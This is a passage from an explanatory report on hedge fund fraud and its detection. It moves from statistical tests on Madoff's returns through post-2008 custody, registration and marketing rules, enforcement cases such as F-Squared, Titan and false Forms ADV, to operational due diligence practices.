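The test for luck would have been no help against Madoff. Fairfield's Sharpe ratio of 2.47 over nearly 18 years gives a t of more than 10, which would be overwhelming evidence of skill if the returns had been real. Bernard and Boyle also tried a measure designed by Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch to stop managers from inflating their scores with options:

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)h) × ln[ (1/N) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ) ]

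Here rₜ is the fund's return in month t, fₜ is the risk-free return, N is the number of months and h is one-twelfth of a year. A higher ρ means the investor dislikes risk more. The result is the fund's annual return above the risk-free rate after a penalty for risk. Fairfield scored about 6% a year however cautious the investor, and beat both the index and the rebuilt strategy. A manager would find it hard to manipulate the measure with real trades, but could do so by inventing them.

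Madoff could have avoided most of the warning signs by reporting less smooth returns. From 1993 to 1999, Gateway returned 10.27% a year, while the Madoff feeder fund in Markopolos's submission returned 15.62%. If Madoff had copied Gateway's monthly returns, added some random variation and reported two percentage points a year more, his fund would have shown losses when Gateway did and moved with the market as a collar should. Its final digits and small losses would have looked normal because they would have come from a real fund.

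An analyst could still test whether the extra two points a year were too good to be true. If the annual gap between the two funds had a standard deviation of four points, the t-statistic for the extra return after T years would be 2 / (4/√T), which takes 16 years to reach 2. Even then, the analyst would conclude only that the manager was slightly better than Gateway's.

The bad months in such a record may prompt clients to withdraw, although reported losses also reduce the balance the fraudster pretends to owe them. The record also lacks the steadiness that attracted cautious investors to Madoff. Bilney thought that dishonest managers might learn to avoid the flags, but that the flags would remain useful because they reflect what managers are tempted to do. That seems right for managers who want to look exceptional. A fraudster content to look fairly good would pass every test here except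 the count of options, and he could pass that too by keeping his fund small. A comparison with outside records, such as the one FTI made between Madoff's paperwork and the DTC's share records, would still expose him, and it requires holdings from only one day.

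## What did the law change after 2008?

No law in 2008 required anyone to compare Madoff's paperwork with an outside record of his holdings. Since 2003 the SEC had required registered advisers to use a qualified custodian, but Madoff's firm was a broker, so it could act as custodian for its own advisory clients. The SEC tightened this custody rule, rule 206(4)-2, in December 2009. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required many more managers to register.

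### The custody rule, step by step

1. **Qualified custodian.** As before, a bank, broker or similar firm must hold clients' assets, either in a separate account for each client or in accounts that contain nothing else.
2. **Statements straight to clients.** The custodian must send each client a statement at least every quarter. Previously an adviser could send the statements itself if an accountant made a surprise check once a year, and the SEC abolished that option. The adviser must also make a "due inquiry" into whether the statements go out. Getting a copy of each one is enough, but seeing them on the custodian's website is not.
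3. **Surprise examination.** Once a year an independent accountant verifies the clients' assets, at a time the accountant chooses and without warning. An accountant who finds a serious discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day.
4. **Internal control report.** If the adviser or a related company is the custodian, an accountant must also report each year on how well it protects the assets. The accountant has to check the holdings against the records of an unrelated custodian, such as the DTC. The accountant must also be registered with, and regularly inspected by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies.
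5. **Audited funds.** The adviser to a private fund can skip the surprise examination and the quarterly statements if an independent accountant audits the fund every year and investors receive the audited accounts. The deadline is 120 days after the year ends, or 180 days for a fund of funds. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these auditors must be registered with the PCAOB too, and the fund needs another audit when it closes.

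The second step deals with a common kind of theft. When it published the new rule, the SEC (2010) cited cases including that of Stratum Wealth Management, whose owner took more than $400,000 from a client's account in under a year and falsified the client's statements. A client who also receives statements from an unrelated bank can see that the money is missing.

### Madoff under the new rule

| Provision | What Madoff could have produced | Would it have stopped him? |
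|---|---|---|
| Qualified custodian | His own brokerage | No |
| Statements from the custodian | The statements his staff already printed | No |
| Surprise examination | A certificate from an accountant | Only if the accountant was honest and asked outsiders |
| Internal control report | Holdings matched to the DTC's records | Probably |
| Audit of a feeder fund | Accounts that relied on his statements | Only if the auditor looked beyond them |

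The internal control report would have hurt Madoff most, because an accountant who asked the DTC for one day's record would have seen the gap that FTI later found.

The rule still depends on an honest auditor, since an accountant like Friehling could have lied, but it makes a dishonest one harder to find. Friehling's firm was not registered with the PCAOB, so Madoff would have had to hire a firm that was, or Friehling would have had to register and open his work to inspectors.

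The audited-fund alternative is weaker. Madoff's feeder funds already had annual audits, and PricewaterhouseCoopers firms audited Fairfield Sentry for years. A custodian's confirmation doesn't protect the auditor if the custodian is committing the fraud. The same audit works much better at an ordinary hedge fund, where a large bank holds the assets and has no reason to lie for the manager.

The SEC admitted in its release that no set of rules would prevent all fraud. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the custody rule applies only to advisers that are "registered or required to be registered", and Madoff was not registered until 2006.

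### Who has to register

Before Dodd-Frank, an adviser did not have to register if it had had fewer than 15 clients in the past year and didn't advertise itself to the public as an adviser. A fund counted as one client however many people had invested in it, so a manager could run billions of dollars in 14 funds without registering. The limit may explain why Madoff understated his number of clients to the SEC's New York examiners.

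Dodd-Frank abolished this exemption. An adviser that advises only private funds must now register once it manages $150 million in the United States. Below that amount, it is an "exempt reporting adviser", which files part of *Form ADV* and remains subject to the laws against fraud. Advisers to venture capital funds can stay exempt at any size.

An exempt adviser does not have to follow the custody rule and can still be very profitable. A manager who has $149 million, charges 2% of assets and 20% of gains, and reports a 10% gain collects about $6 million in fees that year. Many funds this size have an independent administrator and an annual audit because their investors insist on them, but a fund whose investors don't insist may have neither.

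### Form PF, rewards and brokers' auditors

Dodd-Frank also led to *Form PF*, on which registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds report their funds' size, borrowing and holdings. Regulators wanted the information mainly to spot risks to the financial system. The form is confidential, so investors can't use it to check a manager, and managers supply the figures themselves. An examiner could still catch a manager whose figures don't match the returns in the fund's marketing.

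The Act also extended rewards for whistleblowers beyond insider trading cases. Someone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

Whistleblower rewards do little about the main failure in the Madoff case, which was that the SEC had enough complaints to act on and didn't. They could do more to persuade people who kept quiet, such as the staff at Renaissance and Madoff's own programmers. An employee convicted over the fraud can't collect, so the money mainly appeals to people who would come forward early.

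Finally, the Act gave the PCAOB authority over the auditors of all brokers, including privately owned firms like Madoff's. Friehling would have had to register with it even without the custody rule.

### The European depositary

The European Union sought to protect investors by putting a bank's money at risk rather than by requiring an accountant's visit. Under its 2011 directive on alternative investment fund managers, a category that includes hedge funds, each fund with a fully authorised manager must appoint a depositary, usually a bank. The depositary holds the fund's shares and bonds, and verifies that the fund owns any assets that cannot be held in custody, such as private loans. It also monitors the fund's cash and checks that the fund values its own shares properly. The manager cannot be the depositary, but a prime broker can if it separates this work from its trading business.

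If the depositary loses securities it holds, it must replace them or pay their value, unless it can prove that an outside event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss. The EU's detailed rules treat a security as lost even if the fund never owned it, which covers Madoff's imaginary shares. Handing the assets to another firm doesn't normally end the depositary's liability. The Luxembourg fund LuxAlpha had this arrangement, with UBS as its depositary while Madoff's firm supposedly held the shares.

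The depositary's incentives are the reverse of a feeder's. Suppose it charges 0.02% a year on a €1 billion fund, or €200,000, and would have to replace the full €1 billion if the shares did not exist. The fee covers the expected loss only if the chance of such a fraud is below one in 5,000 a year. For the feeder in the earlier calculation, the break-even chance was about 29%.

The European rule has gaps too. Managers can usually avoid it if they manage less than €100 million in funds that borrow, or less than €500 million in certain funds that don't. The depositary also doesn't guarantee prices. If a fund really owns a private loan and the manager values it at twice what it is worth, the depositary hasn't lost any of the fund's assets.

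### Whether registration reduced misreporting

The US rules on registration changed back and forth, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. The SEC made many hedge fund advisers register by February 2006, a federal court struck down that requirement in June 2006, and Dodd-Frank brought registration back in 2012. Researchers could compare funds that a change affected with funds that it didn't:

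effect = (change at affected funds) − (change at other funds)

For the shortage of small losses described in the last section, suppose that an honest group of funds would report 500. If affected funds reported 430 before a change and 470 after it, while unaffected funds went from 430 to 440, the estimated effect is 30 more small losses (40 − 10). Subtracting the unaffected funds' increase removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry, such as a rising market.

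Dimmock and Gerken studied these legal changes in a 2016 paper and found that misreporting fell when hedge funds came under SEC oversight. Honigsberg found a similar result from the same sequence of rules and traced part of the improvement to funds that hired or changed their auditor once they had to disclose who it was. Public disclosure therefore seems to explain some of the improvement, because a manager who has to name an obscure auditor on a public form may prefer to hire a better one.

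This is good evidence that registration makes managers report more honestly. But both papers measure small distortions in real funds' returns, and neither shows that registration prevents theft. A fund with no trades could pass the same tests. The data also come from funds that chose to report to commercial databases, and some may have stopped reporting when the rules changed.

### The argument about cost

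The industry objected to the custody rule. The law firm O'Melveny (2009) argued that the SEC's draft went too far, imposed significant costs and failed to fix the existing rule's shortcomings. The SEC received more than 1,300 comment letters, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from smaller advisory firms. It changed the rule to meet the main complaint. According to the National Law Review, the final version spares advisers that have custody only because they deduct their fees from clients' accounts.

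Smaller firms had a point, because the cost of a check does not rise in proportion to a fund's size. If an annual audit costs $50,000, that is 0.05% of a $100 million fund but only 0.005% of a $1 billion fund. Counting only investors' losses, audits are worth their cost if each year they prevent a total loss at one in 2,000 of the smaller funds or one in 20,000 of the larger ones.

About 2% of the funds in Bollen and Pool's sample faced SEC action or lawsuits over 15 years, or roughly one in 675 a year if they all lasted the whole period. Many closed sooner, so the annual rate was higher, but most cases did not wipe out the fund. On these rough numbers, the audit is easily worth its price for a large fund, while for a small one the price and the benefit are close.

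The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, such as the withdrawals from other advisers that Gurun and colleagues measured. If better checks would have prevented even a small share of those withdrawals, the case for auditing small funds becomes much stronger. But small frauds rarely make headlines, so this argument also works best for large funds.

### Rules struck down, withdrawn and delayed

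In 2023 the SEC adopted a package of rules for private fund advisers. One would have required registered advisers to get an annual audit of every private fund they advised, according to Atwood's *Comment period reopened on proposal to enhance advisers’ protection of crypto* (2023). This would have ended the choice between an audit and a surprise examination. A federal appeals court struck down the whole package in June 2024, ruling that the SEC had no authority to adopt it.

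A second proposal, the SEC's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023), would have widened the custody rule itself, which covers "funds and securities". According to AIMA, which represents hedge funds, the proposal would have added other positions in a client's account, including physical property, loans and some digital assets, and presumed that an adviser with discretion to trade a client's assets had custody of them. The law firm Bressler describes a "roar of opposition" from the industry, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

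Regulators also adopted a longer version of Form PF in February 2024 but have repeatedly postponed it. The original compliance date was 12 March 2025, and the fourth postponement moved it to 1 July 2027, according to Proskauer's *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that the latest delay spares advisers from paying for changes that the agencies may abandon.

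In April 2026 the SEC (2026) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, proposed raising the threshold for filing Form PF from $150 million to $1 billion. The threshold at which hedge fund advisers must give the most detailed information would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. According to SEC estimates reported in Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026), about half of current filers could stop filing, while the form would still cover over 90% of private funds' gross assets. This is a reasonable trade-off for monitoring the financial system but a less attractive one for catching fraud, because a manager with an invented record is more likely to have $200 million than $20 billion.

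In January 2026 the SEC proposed raising the limit for advisers in its definition of a "small entity" from $25 million to $1 billion, according to Proskauer. The proposal would leave the $150 million threshold for registering unchanged. The SEC (2026) announced that it adopted higher limits on 4 November. They do not exempt anyone from registering, but they require the SEC to consider the burden of new rules on many more firms.

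### The October 2026 custody proposal

On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed to rewrite the custody rule again. Accountants who do audits and examinations under the rule would still have to be independent, but they would no longer have to be registered with, or inspected by, the PCAOB. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), the SEC reasons that PCAOB inspections concentrate on public companies and do not cover work done only for the custody rule. The SEC also expects audits to become cheaper.

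That criticism of the inspections is fair, but the requirement also limits who can do the work. Without it, a two-person firm with no inspected clients could again certify an adviser's assets, as long as it seemed independent. Dodd-Frank would still put brokers' auditors under the board, so a copy of Madoff's exact arrangement would face more scrutiny than a small private fund would.

Most of the proposal concerns crypto assets. An adviser could hold a client's crypto itself when no qualified custodian will take it, according to Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026). The adviser would have to check at least quarterly whether a custodian had become available, and get an internal control report within six months. Two people would have to authorise each transfer, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including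 as to Crypto Assets* (2026).

An adviser that holds the assets itself is in Madoff's position, but crypto allows a check that his clients never had. The adviser's quarterly statements would have to give the address that holds the assets, and anyone can look up an address's balance on a public blockchain. A dishonest adviser could list a stranger's address, so the client would also need proof that the adviser controls the address, such as a small transfer made on request. But private funds with annual audits would not have to send these statements, and most hedge funds choose the audits instead.

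The SEC has asked for comments by 7 December 2026. Only two of its five commissioner seats are filled, according to National Law Review's *Regulatory Update and Recent SEC Actions* (2026), and every investment management item on its agenda is labelled "deregulatory", according to K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). The looser requirements for accountants therefore have a good chance of becoming final.

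Even then, much crypto would remain outside the rule. For clients other than registered funds, such as private funds, the rule covers only crypto that counts as "funds" or "securities". The SEC's view is that Bitcoin, Ether and Solana are generally neither, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026). A registered adviser could therefore run a Bitcoin-only hedge fund whose coins the custody rule does not protect.

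## What may a manager claim about past returns, and who verifies it?

The custody rule helps establish that clients' assets exist, but a manager can obey it and still exaggerate how well those assets have performed. The SEC's marketing rule, Rule 206(4)-1, limits what registered advisers may claim. It replaced a 1961 advertising rule, and advisers have had to follow it since November 2022.

The SEC doesn't approve advertisements before investors see them. It also dropped a proposal to require advisers to review their own advertisements first, according to its *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). An adviser must keep the records behind every return it advertises so that examiners can check the figures later.

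### What the marketing rule requires

The rule bans untrue or misleading statements, and important factual claims that the adviser could not support if the SEC asked. It also sets conditions for presenting particular kinds of returns.

| What the manager wants to show | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Returns before fees (gross) | Returns after fees (net), at least as prominent and covering the same period |
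| Returns of any portfolio except a private fund | Results for one, five and ten years, or the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter |
| Returns of accounts similar to the one on offer | All such accounts, unless leaving some out does not make the results materially better |
| Returns on part of a portfolio ("extracted performance") | The whole portfolio's results, or an offer to send them promptly |
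| Returns earned at a former firm ("predecessor performance") | Similar accounts, and the same people or algorithm responsible |
| Returns that no portfolio earned ("hypothetical performance") | An audience suited to the figures, and an explanation of their assumptions and risks |

The third row is aimed at managers who open eight small accounts and show investors only the best one.

The exception for private funds gives hedge fund managers more choice over which returns to advertise. Suppose a fund lost 12% in its first year, then gained 3% and 25%, for a compound return of about 4.2% a year. A manager of ordinary client accounts with the same record would have to show all three years. A hedge fund manager has no set periods to follow, and only the general ban on misleading claims prevents them from advertising the 25% alone.

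A manager who changes firms usually wants to take their record along. The new firm can advertise that record only if the people mainly responsible for the old results manage the accounts there, and the advertisement must make clear that the returns came from elsewhere. The firm also needs the old accounts' documents, which often belong to the former employer, so a trader may be unable to advertise excellent past returns. The SEC expected only about 2% of advisers, or 275 firms, to use performance records from other firms. The rule also lets a firm carry over returns that an algorithm produced at another firm.

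### Returns that nobody earned

Hypothetical performance includes back-tests, model portfolios, and targeted or projected returns. The SEC worried that managers would use hindsight, or advertise only the luckiest of many models. No money is at risk in a model, so its manager can also take chances that would frighten a real investor.

One commenter on the proposal wanted the SEC to ban hypothetical returns from advertisements, and others wanted to limit them to professional investors. The SEC instead let advisers judge their audience. An adviser must adopt policies designed to keep the figures relevant to the audience's finances and goals. It must also give readers enough information to understand how it calculated the figures and the risks of relying on them. The SEC estimated that half of all advisers would advertise hypothetical returns.

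Returns on a manager's own money are not hypothetical, so a manager could try to avoid the conditions on hypothetical returns by putting $100 into each of many strategies. To prevent this, the SEC requires the sum to be large enough to show that the manager isn't dodging the rule, unless the manager can show in some other way that they intend to offer the strategy.

The conditions don't apply when a manager shows a back-test to a private fund investor in a one-on-one communication, or sends it to someone who asked for it unprompted. This is a large gap because hedge fund managers do much of their selling in private meetings. The laws against fraud still apply.

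The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule 4.41 requires simulated results to carry a standard warning that they do not represent actual trading, may misjudge the effect of thin markets, and come from programs designed with the benefit of hindsight. Regulators can easily check whether an advertisement includes the warning. But the same warning appears beside careful simulations and worthless ones, so it can't help readers tell them apart.

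### What the SEC's staff has relaxed

The SEC's staff interprets the rule in published answers, which have no legal force. In March 2025 the staff relaxed its treatment of returns on part of a portfolio and of measures such as the Sharpe ratio, according to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A manager can now show these before fees, without also showing them after fees, if the advertisement labels them as gross and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently and over a period at least as long.

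The fund in the earlier example earns 12% a year and has a Sharpe ratio of 2. If those are its results before fees, then fees of 2% of assets and 20% of profits reduce the return to 7.6% and the ratio to roughly 1. The manager can publish the ratio of 2 and leave readers to work out the lower one. The staff reasoned that calculating such measures after fees can be impossible or confusing. That is true of some measures, but calculating a whole fund's Sharpe ratio after fees requires only its monthly returns after fees.

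In January 2026 the staff relaxed its position on fees. If a manager charged early clients 0.5% and plans to charge new ones 2%, a 10% gross return is 9.5% after the old fee and 8% after the new one. Under the 2021 release, the manager had to use the higher fee. The staff now says 9.5% can be acceptable, depending on the circumstances and what the advertisement discloses.

The staff has been stricter about borrowing. Some private funds buy an investment with a bank loan and collect investors' cash later, which shortens the period over which they calculate the return. If $100 becomes $150 in three years, the annual return is 14.5%, but it rises to 22.5%, ignoring interest, if investors' cash goes in only for the last two years. Since 2024 the staff has said that a manager who includes the loan's effect in the net return must also include it in the gross return.

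### F-Squared: a real fund business with an invented past

F-Squared Investments, an investment adviser, began selling a strategy called AlphaSector in 2008. The strategy used recent price trends to move money among exchange-traded funds, each covering one sector of the US stock market. F-Squared told investors that real client money had followed the strategy since April 2001. The SEC found that the figures for 2001 to 2008 came from a back-test.

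F-Squared also mistakenly applied the back-test's buy and sell signals about a week too early, before the price changes that produced them. Suppose a sector rises or falls by 2% each week with equal probability, and the rule is to hold it for a week after a rise and otherwise stay in cash. Since past weeks predict nothing, the rule earns nothing on average. If the signal is applied a week early, the back-test holds the sector only in the weeks when it rises. With 26 such weeks in a year, it shows a gain of 67% (1.02^26 = 1.67). F-Squared's rule was less extreme, but according to the SEC the error inflated the results by about 350%.

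By 2014 investors had more than $25 billion following F-Squared's strategies. That December the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million, and in 2017 a jury found its co-founder and former chief executive, Howard Present, liable for fraud. Virtus, a mutual fund company that had sold AlphaSector funds, paid $16.5 million. In 2016 the SEC penalised 13 more advisers that had repeated F-Squared's claims without enough evidence. Like Madoff's feeder funds, they had passed on another firm's record to their clients.

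The clients' assets were real, so a custodian could not have exposed this fraud, but an investor could have by asking for one client's account statement from before 2008.

### Titan: three weeks presented as a year

Titan Global Capital Management, a New York firm that sold investments through a mobile app, was the first adviser the SEC charged under the new marketing rule. In August 2023 the SEC said Titan's website had advertised annualised returns as high as 2,700% for a crypto strategy. The figure was hypothetical and assumed the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year.

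A return of 2,700% multiplies money by 28. To reach that annualized rate, the strategy needed to gain only about 21% in its first three weeks (28^(3/52) = 1.21), which an ordinary jump in crypto prices can produce. Titan agreed to pay a penalty of $850,000 and return about $192,000, without admitting or denying the findings, which also covered other failings.

The SEC charged nine more advisers that September for showing hypothetical returns on their websites without the required policies. Most enforcement of the rule so far has involved hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. That may only be because these violations are the easiest to spot, since examiners can find them by reading public websites.

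### What GIPS verification covers

Many institutions want managers to follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The whole firm has to comply, so it can't apply the standards only to its best products.

The code's main tool is the composite, a group of all the accounts a firm manages with a similar strategy. The firm has to define each composite by strategy, not by results, and keep closed accounts in its history. Suppose a firm runs three similar accounts. One has $50 million and gains 10%, another has $30 million and gains 8%, and the third has $20 million, loses 5% and closes at the end of the year. The composite's return is 6.4%, weighted by size. Without the closed account it would be 9.25%.

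GIPS does not allow firms to join simulated returns to real ones, so F-Squared's record would have broken the standards. The SEC applies its own definitions, and it treats a composite of extracts from several portfolios as hypothetical even when the composite complies with GIPS.

A firm can hire an independent verifier to test whether it has designed proper procedures for building composites and calculating returns and follows them throughout the business. The verifier examines a sample of accounts. If three of a firm's 400 accounts are in the wrong composite and the verifier picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 14%. Good verifiers look harder at unusual accounts, but they still don't recalculate everything. A firm that mentions its verification therefore has to state that the verification gives no assurance about any particular performance report.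 An investor who wants more assurance can ask whether the verifier has also done a performance examination, which tests one composite in detail.

Verification also depends on accurate records. If a manager forges valuations and account statements, the firm can still calculate returns from them exactly as the standards require.

### What an SEC filing proves

Investors often treat an SEC filing as a sign that somebody has checked the firm. Two forms cause particular confusion:

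- *Form ADV* comes from exempt reporting advisers as well as registered ones, and the SEC does not review the abilities or qualifications of the exempt ones, as the SEC warned in an investor alert.
- *Form D* is a notice that a company or fund is selling securities without registering them. The SEC doesn't verify its accuracy, according to Securities Lawyer 101, a law blog, and the SEC says the form has nothing to do with whether a firm has a licence.

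Either form proves that somebody submitted it. Opalesque (2026) called an exempt adviser's filing "a cheap and convincing badge of legitimacy".

### The 38 suits over false filings

On 27 August 2026 the SEC sued 38 entities in Colorado's federal court over Forms ADV they had filed in 2025 and 2026 as exempt reporting advisers. In *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the SEC alleged that the entities gave Colorado addresses where they had no presence, and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. It also alleged that their ownership details and figures were identical or nearly identical to those of many other supposed advisers.

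The entities also claimed that one of two accounting firms had audited their private funds, but the SEC could find neither firm in any public register of accountants. Even Madoff's auditor was a real accountant. An investor could have discovered that the two firms were missing by searching the same registers.

Some of the filings came from internet addresses abroad. Apexium Securities listed a Colorado office but connected from Hong Kong, according to Protos' *Crypto advisors used SEC certificates that were never issued*, and Web3 University connected from mainland China. A few of the 38, such as LinkedIn Research Institute Ltd., had names that resembled those of well-known companies.

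Some websites displayed a certificate of SEC registration, though the SEC does not issue certificates to any adviser, registered or exempt. According to the SEC, the fake certificates carried the real file numbers that the entities had received when they submitted their forms, along with a false statement that the SEC had granted "SEC RIA permission" (RIA stands for registered investment adviser). An investor who looked up the number would have found a matching entry on an official website. The entry would also have listed the firm as an exempt reporting adviser, which may legally advise only private funds, not individuals.

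Claims about returns were sometimes far less careful than the paperwork. Protos reported consumer complaints that Absolutaris Base, one of the 38, had advertised gains of 20% to 60% a month. At 20% a month, $1,000 would grow to about $8,900 in a year, and at 60% it would grow to about $281,000.

In its complaints, the SEC accuses the entities of making false filings and failing to provide records it requested, but not of stealing. It is seeking civil penalties and orders barring them from filing as exempt advisers again, and it has had their forms removed from its website. These are still allegations, and the SEC has not said how much money investors lost.

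A later case better shows how such filings can help a fraudster. In November 2026 the SEC accused eight entities of taking more than $37 million through fake advisers and crypto trading platforms (*Eight Entities Used Fake Crypto Asset Trading Platforms*, 2026). They allegedly recruited investors through social media and group chats, and sent those who had doubts to fake certificates and real filings. Mint's *Fake advisors, crypto exchanges used social media to swindle $37 million* reported that two of the eight had filed false Forms ADV that named fictitious people as contacts.

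The SEC had brought similar cases before. In November 2025 it sued six supposed advisers over false forms linked to an alleged "ramp-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters push up a share price and then sell, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026). Another firm, Wisdom Capital, filed a false form in December 2023. The SEC sued it in August 2024, and a court ordered it to pay over $1.1 million in August 2026, according to the SEC's *Wisdom Capital Management Group Ltd* (2026). The order came two years and eight months after the filing, while each adviser and platform in the $37 million case operated for about six months before its operators abandoned it. Investors would gain more if the SEC checked addresses and auditors when the forms arrived than if it sued afterwards.

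## What do institutional investors check before they invest?

Regulators seldom check a manager's claims before investors see them, so pension funds, endowments and other institutional investors do much of the checking themselves. Operational due diligence (ODD) is usually done by a different team from the one that judges the strategy.

These teams are small. The Standards Board for Alternative Investments (SBAI), which sets voluntary standards for the industry, covered 44 institutions with more than $2 trillion between them in its *Operational Due Diligence Practices Survey* (2024). Of these institutions, 70% had a dedicated ODD team, most often of one to four people, and 59% used outside consultants.

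*Trust and Delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on what these reviews find. It analyzes 444 reports that one specialist firm wrote on hedge funds between 2003 and 2008. Each report was 100 to 200 pages long, took four to eight weeks and cost about $12,500.

### Questionnaire and background check

A review usually starts with a questionnaire about the firm's owners, staff, service providers, valuation methods and legal history. In the SBAI survey, 59% of investors wrote their own questions, 18% relied on documents the manager had prepared and 14% used industry templates. The answers aren't proof, but they commit the manager to statements the investor can compare with what other people say.

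Investors can also learn from vague answers. DiligenceVault's *Boston Manager Research and ODD Roundtable 2026* (2026) describes an event where one participant said that some managers explain their risk controls in detail, while others spend three paragraphs on how important risk management is to them. DiligenceVault sells questionnaire software, and its write-ups of such events are a reasonable guide to investors' opinions but a poor one to how common a problem is.

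The investor then searches court records, regulators' files and press reports to look for hidden lawsuits, regulatory penalties or invented careers among the firm and its senior staff. In the study by Brown and colleagues, managers signed a yes-or-no form about past legal and regulatory trouble, and the specialist firm compared it with outside records. About 300 of the funds claimed a clean history, but 41 of those, roughly one in seven, had a problem. Another 6% of all the funds admitted some problems and left out others. The managers did this even though they knew the firm's job was to check.

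Many of these omissions concerned lawsuits, which large funds attract even when their managers are honest. Managers misstated their lawsuits at 17% of the funds and their regulatory history at 6%. The check also works only if past misconduct left a public record, so it would miss a first-time fraudster.

### Asking the outside firms

Next, the investor contacts the administrator, custodian, banks and auditor directly. It should find their contact details independently, because a manager who invents an auditor can also supply a phone number for it. These calls can reveal an account that doesn't exist, an exaggerated fund size or a service provider that has never heard of the fund.

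In 10% of the reports, the fund's stated assets disagreed with another source, and in a further 8% the specialist firm could not confirm them. Stated returns disagreed with another source in 5% of reports and could not be confirmed in 9%. Some of these cases probably resulted from poor memory or missing paperwork. About a fifth of managers said something in interviews that their own documents contradicted, including one who overstated the fund's assets by more than $300 million.

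Auditors were the least helpful. Most would answer only the simplest questions, and some would not confirm that the fund was a client even when the manager had given permission. The specialist firm sometimes got the audited accounts from the administrator instead, which is better than getting them from the manager but doesn't prove that the auditor signed them.

Confirming a fund's assets also doesn't reveal its debts. If a custodian confirms $200 million of securities and the fund owes $80 million to a lender the investor doesn't know about, the fund is worth only $120 million. The investor needs the audited accounts and the lenders' records to find the loan. Confirmation also depends on the outside firms being independent, which Madoff's brokerage was not. Brown and colleagues quote Madoff recommending the check after his conviction: "You must do a third-party check."

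### What an administrator verifies

A good administrator gets the fund's cash balances and holdings directly from its banks and brokers, compares them with the manager's records and investigates any differences. It also uses prices from independent sources for listed securities when it calculates the NAV. These checks would expose a manager who reports shares that the fund doesn't own or a closing price that the market never reached.

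An administrator's check is much weaker for assets without a market price. Suppose a fund reports $90 million of listed shares and a private loan it values at $10 million. The administrator can check the shares, but it may enter the manager's figure for the loan. If the loan is really worth $4 million, the fund's true NAV is $94 million, and new investors pay about 6% too much for their shares in the fund.

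An administrator also doesn't normally vouch for returns from before it was hired, or look for other accounts the manager ran and closed, so its name in a brochure is little evidence that an early track record is reliable.

Even its ordinary duties vary. According to DiligenceVault's *London ODD Roundtable 2026* (2026), practitioners warned that one firm may calculate the NAV while another firm, or no one, controls cash, so the investor has to read the contract. They also discussed SOC 1 reports, in which an accountant assesses the controls at a service provider that affect its clients' accounts. A Type I report describes the controls on one date, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period. The provider can limit which controls the accountant looks at, so a clean report may leave out an important one.

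Independent administrators have become more common among funds that buy private assets, where managers have the most freedom in pricing their holdings. The investment consultant Cambridge Associates reviews 200 to 300 such funds a year, and its *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026) found that 87% of managers used an outside administrator in 2025, up from 65% in 2018. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Alternative Investment Due Diligence* (2019), which summarised a 2014 note by SEC staff on how advisers vet funds, warned managers without an outside administrator to expect harder questions.

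### Why some investors want their own account

The same SEC note listed separately managed accounts as one way for investors to check what managers tell them. The investor opens an account in its own name with a custodian it chooses, and lets the manager trade in it but not withdraw money. The investor can then see every position and can end the manager's permission without waiting for a fund's withdrawal date. JD Supra quotes the SEC staff as saying that investors use these accounts "to gain full transparency and control".

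When investors hire their own custodian to hold the account, the manager cannot invent trades, because the statements come from the custodian. Madoff's clients did not have this protection.

The arrangement doesn't verify anything the manager did earlier or stop the manager from favouring other clients. A manager who buys shares for ten accounts in the morning and decides in the evening which account gets which trade can give the day's most profitable trades to the accounts that pay the highest fees. An investor in one of the other accounts who sees only that account will find poor results and no evidence of cheating.

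Managed accounts also have drawbacks. The investor takes on the record-keeping that an administrator would do for a fund. If the account uses borrowed money, the investor may owe the broker more than they put in, whereas a fund shareholder usually cannot lose more than they paid. Managers have to run each account separately, so they tend to offer them only to large clients.

### Who can move the money

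The investor then asks who can send money out of the fund's accounts, and to whom. The specialist firm in Brown and colleagues' study looked for funds where every transfer needed approval from both someone at the manager and someone at an independent firm. Only a quarter of the funds met that standard. Requiring two signatures adds little protection if both signers are partners who would steal together.

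Here too the manager's description was often wrong. In 16% of the reports, the manager and the administrator described the approval process differently. An investor can find out which description is right by asking the bank for the signing instructions it holds, but still has to rely on the bank to follow them.

Some funds still lack basic controls. The operational due diligence firm Castle Hall says that 10% of funds let one person approve a transfer and 6% don't verify new payment instructions (Knab, 2025, *How fund managers can ace Operational Due Diligence before investors even ask*). The article promotes Castle Hall's services, so the figures may be high.

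### How the fund sets prices

ODD reviewers don't normally value a fund's assets themselves. According to Cambridge Associates' *ODD in Focus*, they look at whether the manager has a written policy, whether people outside the investment team can overrule a price, and whether the manager tests old valuations against later sales. The last of these is the most useful because it uses numbers the manager cannot choose:

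valuation error = last reported value / sale price − 1

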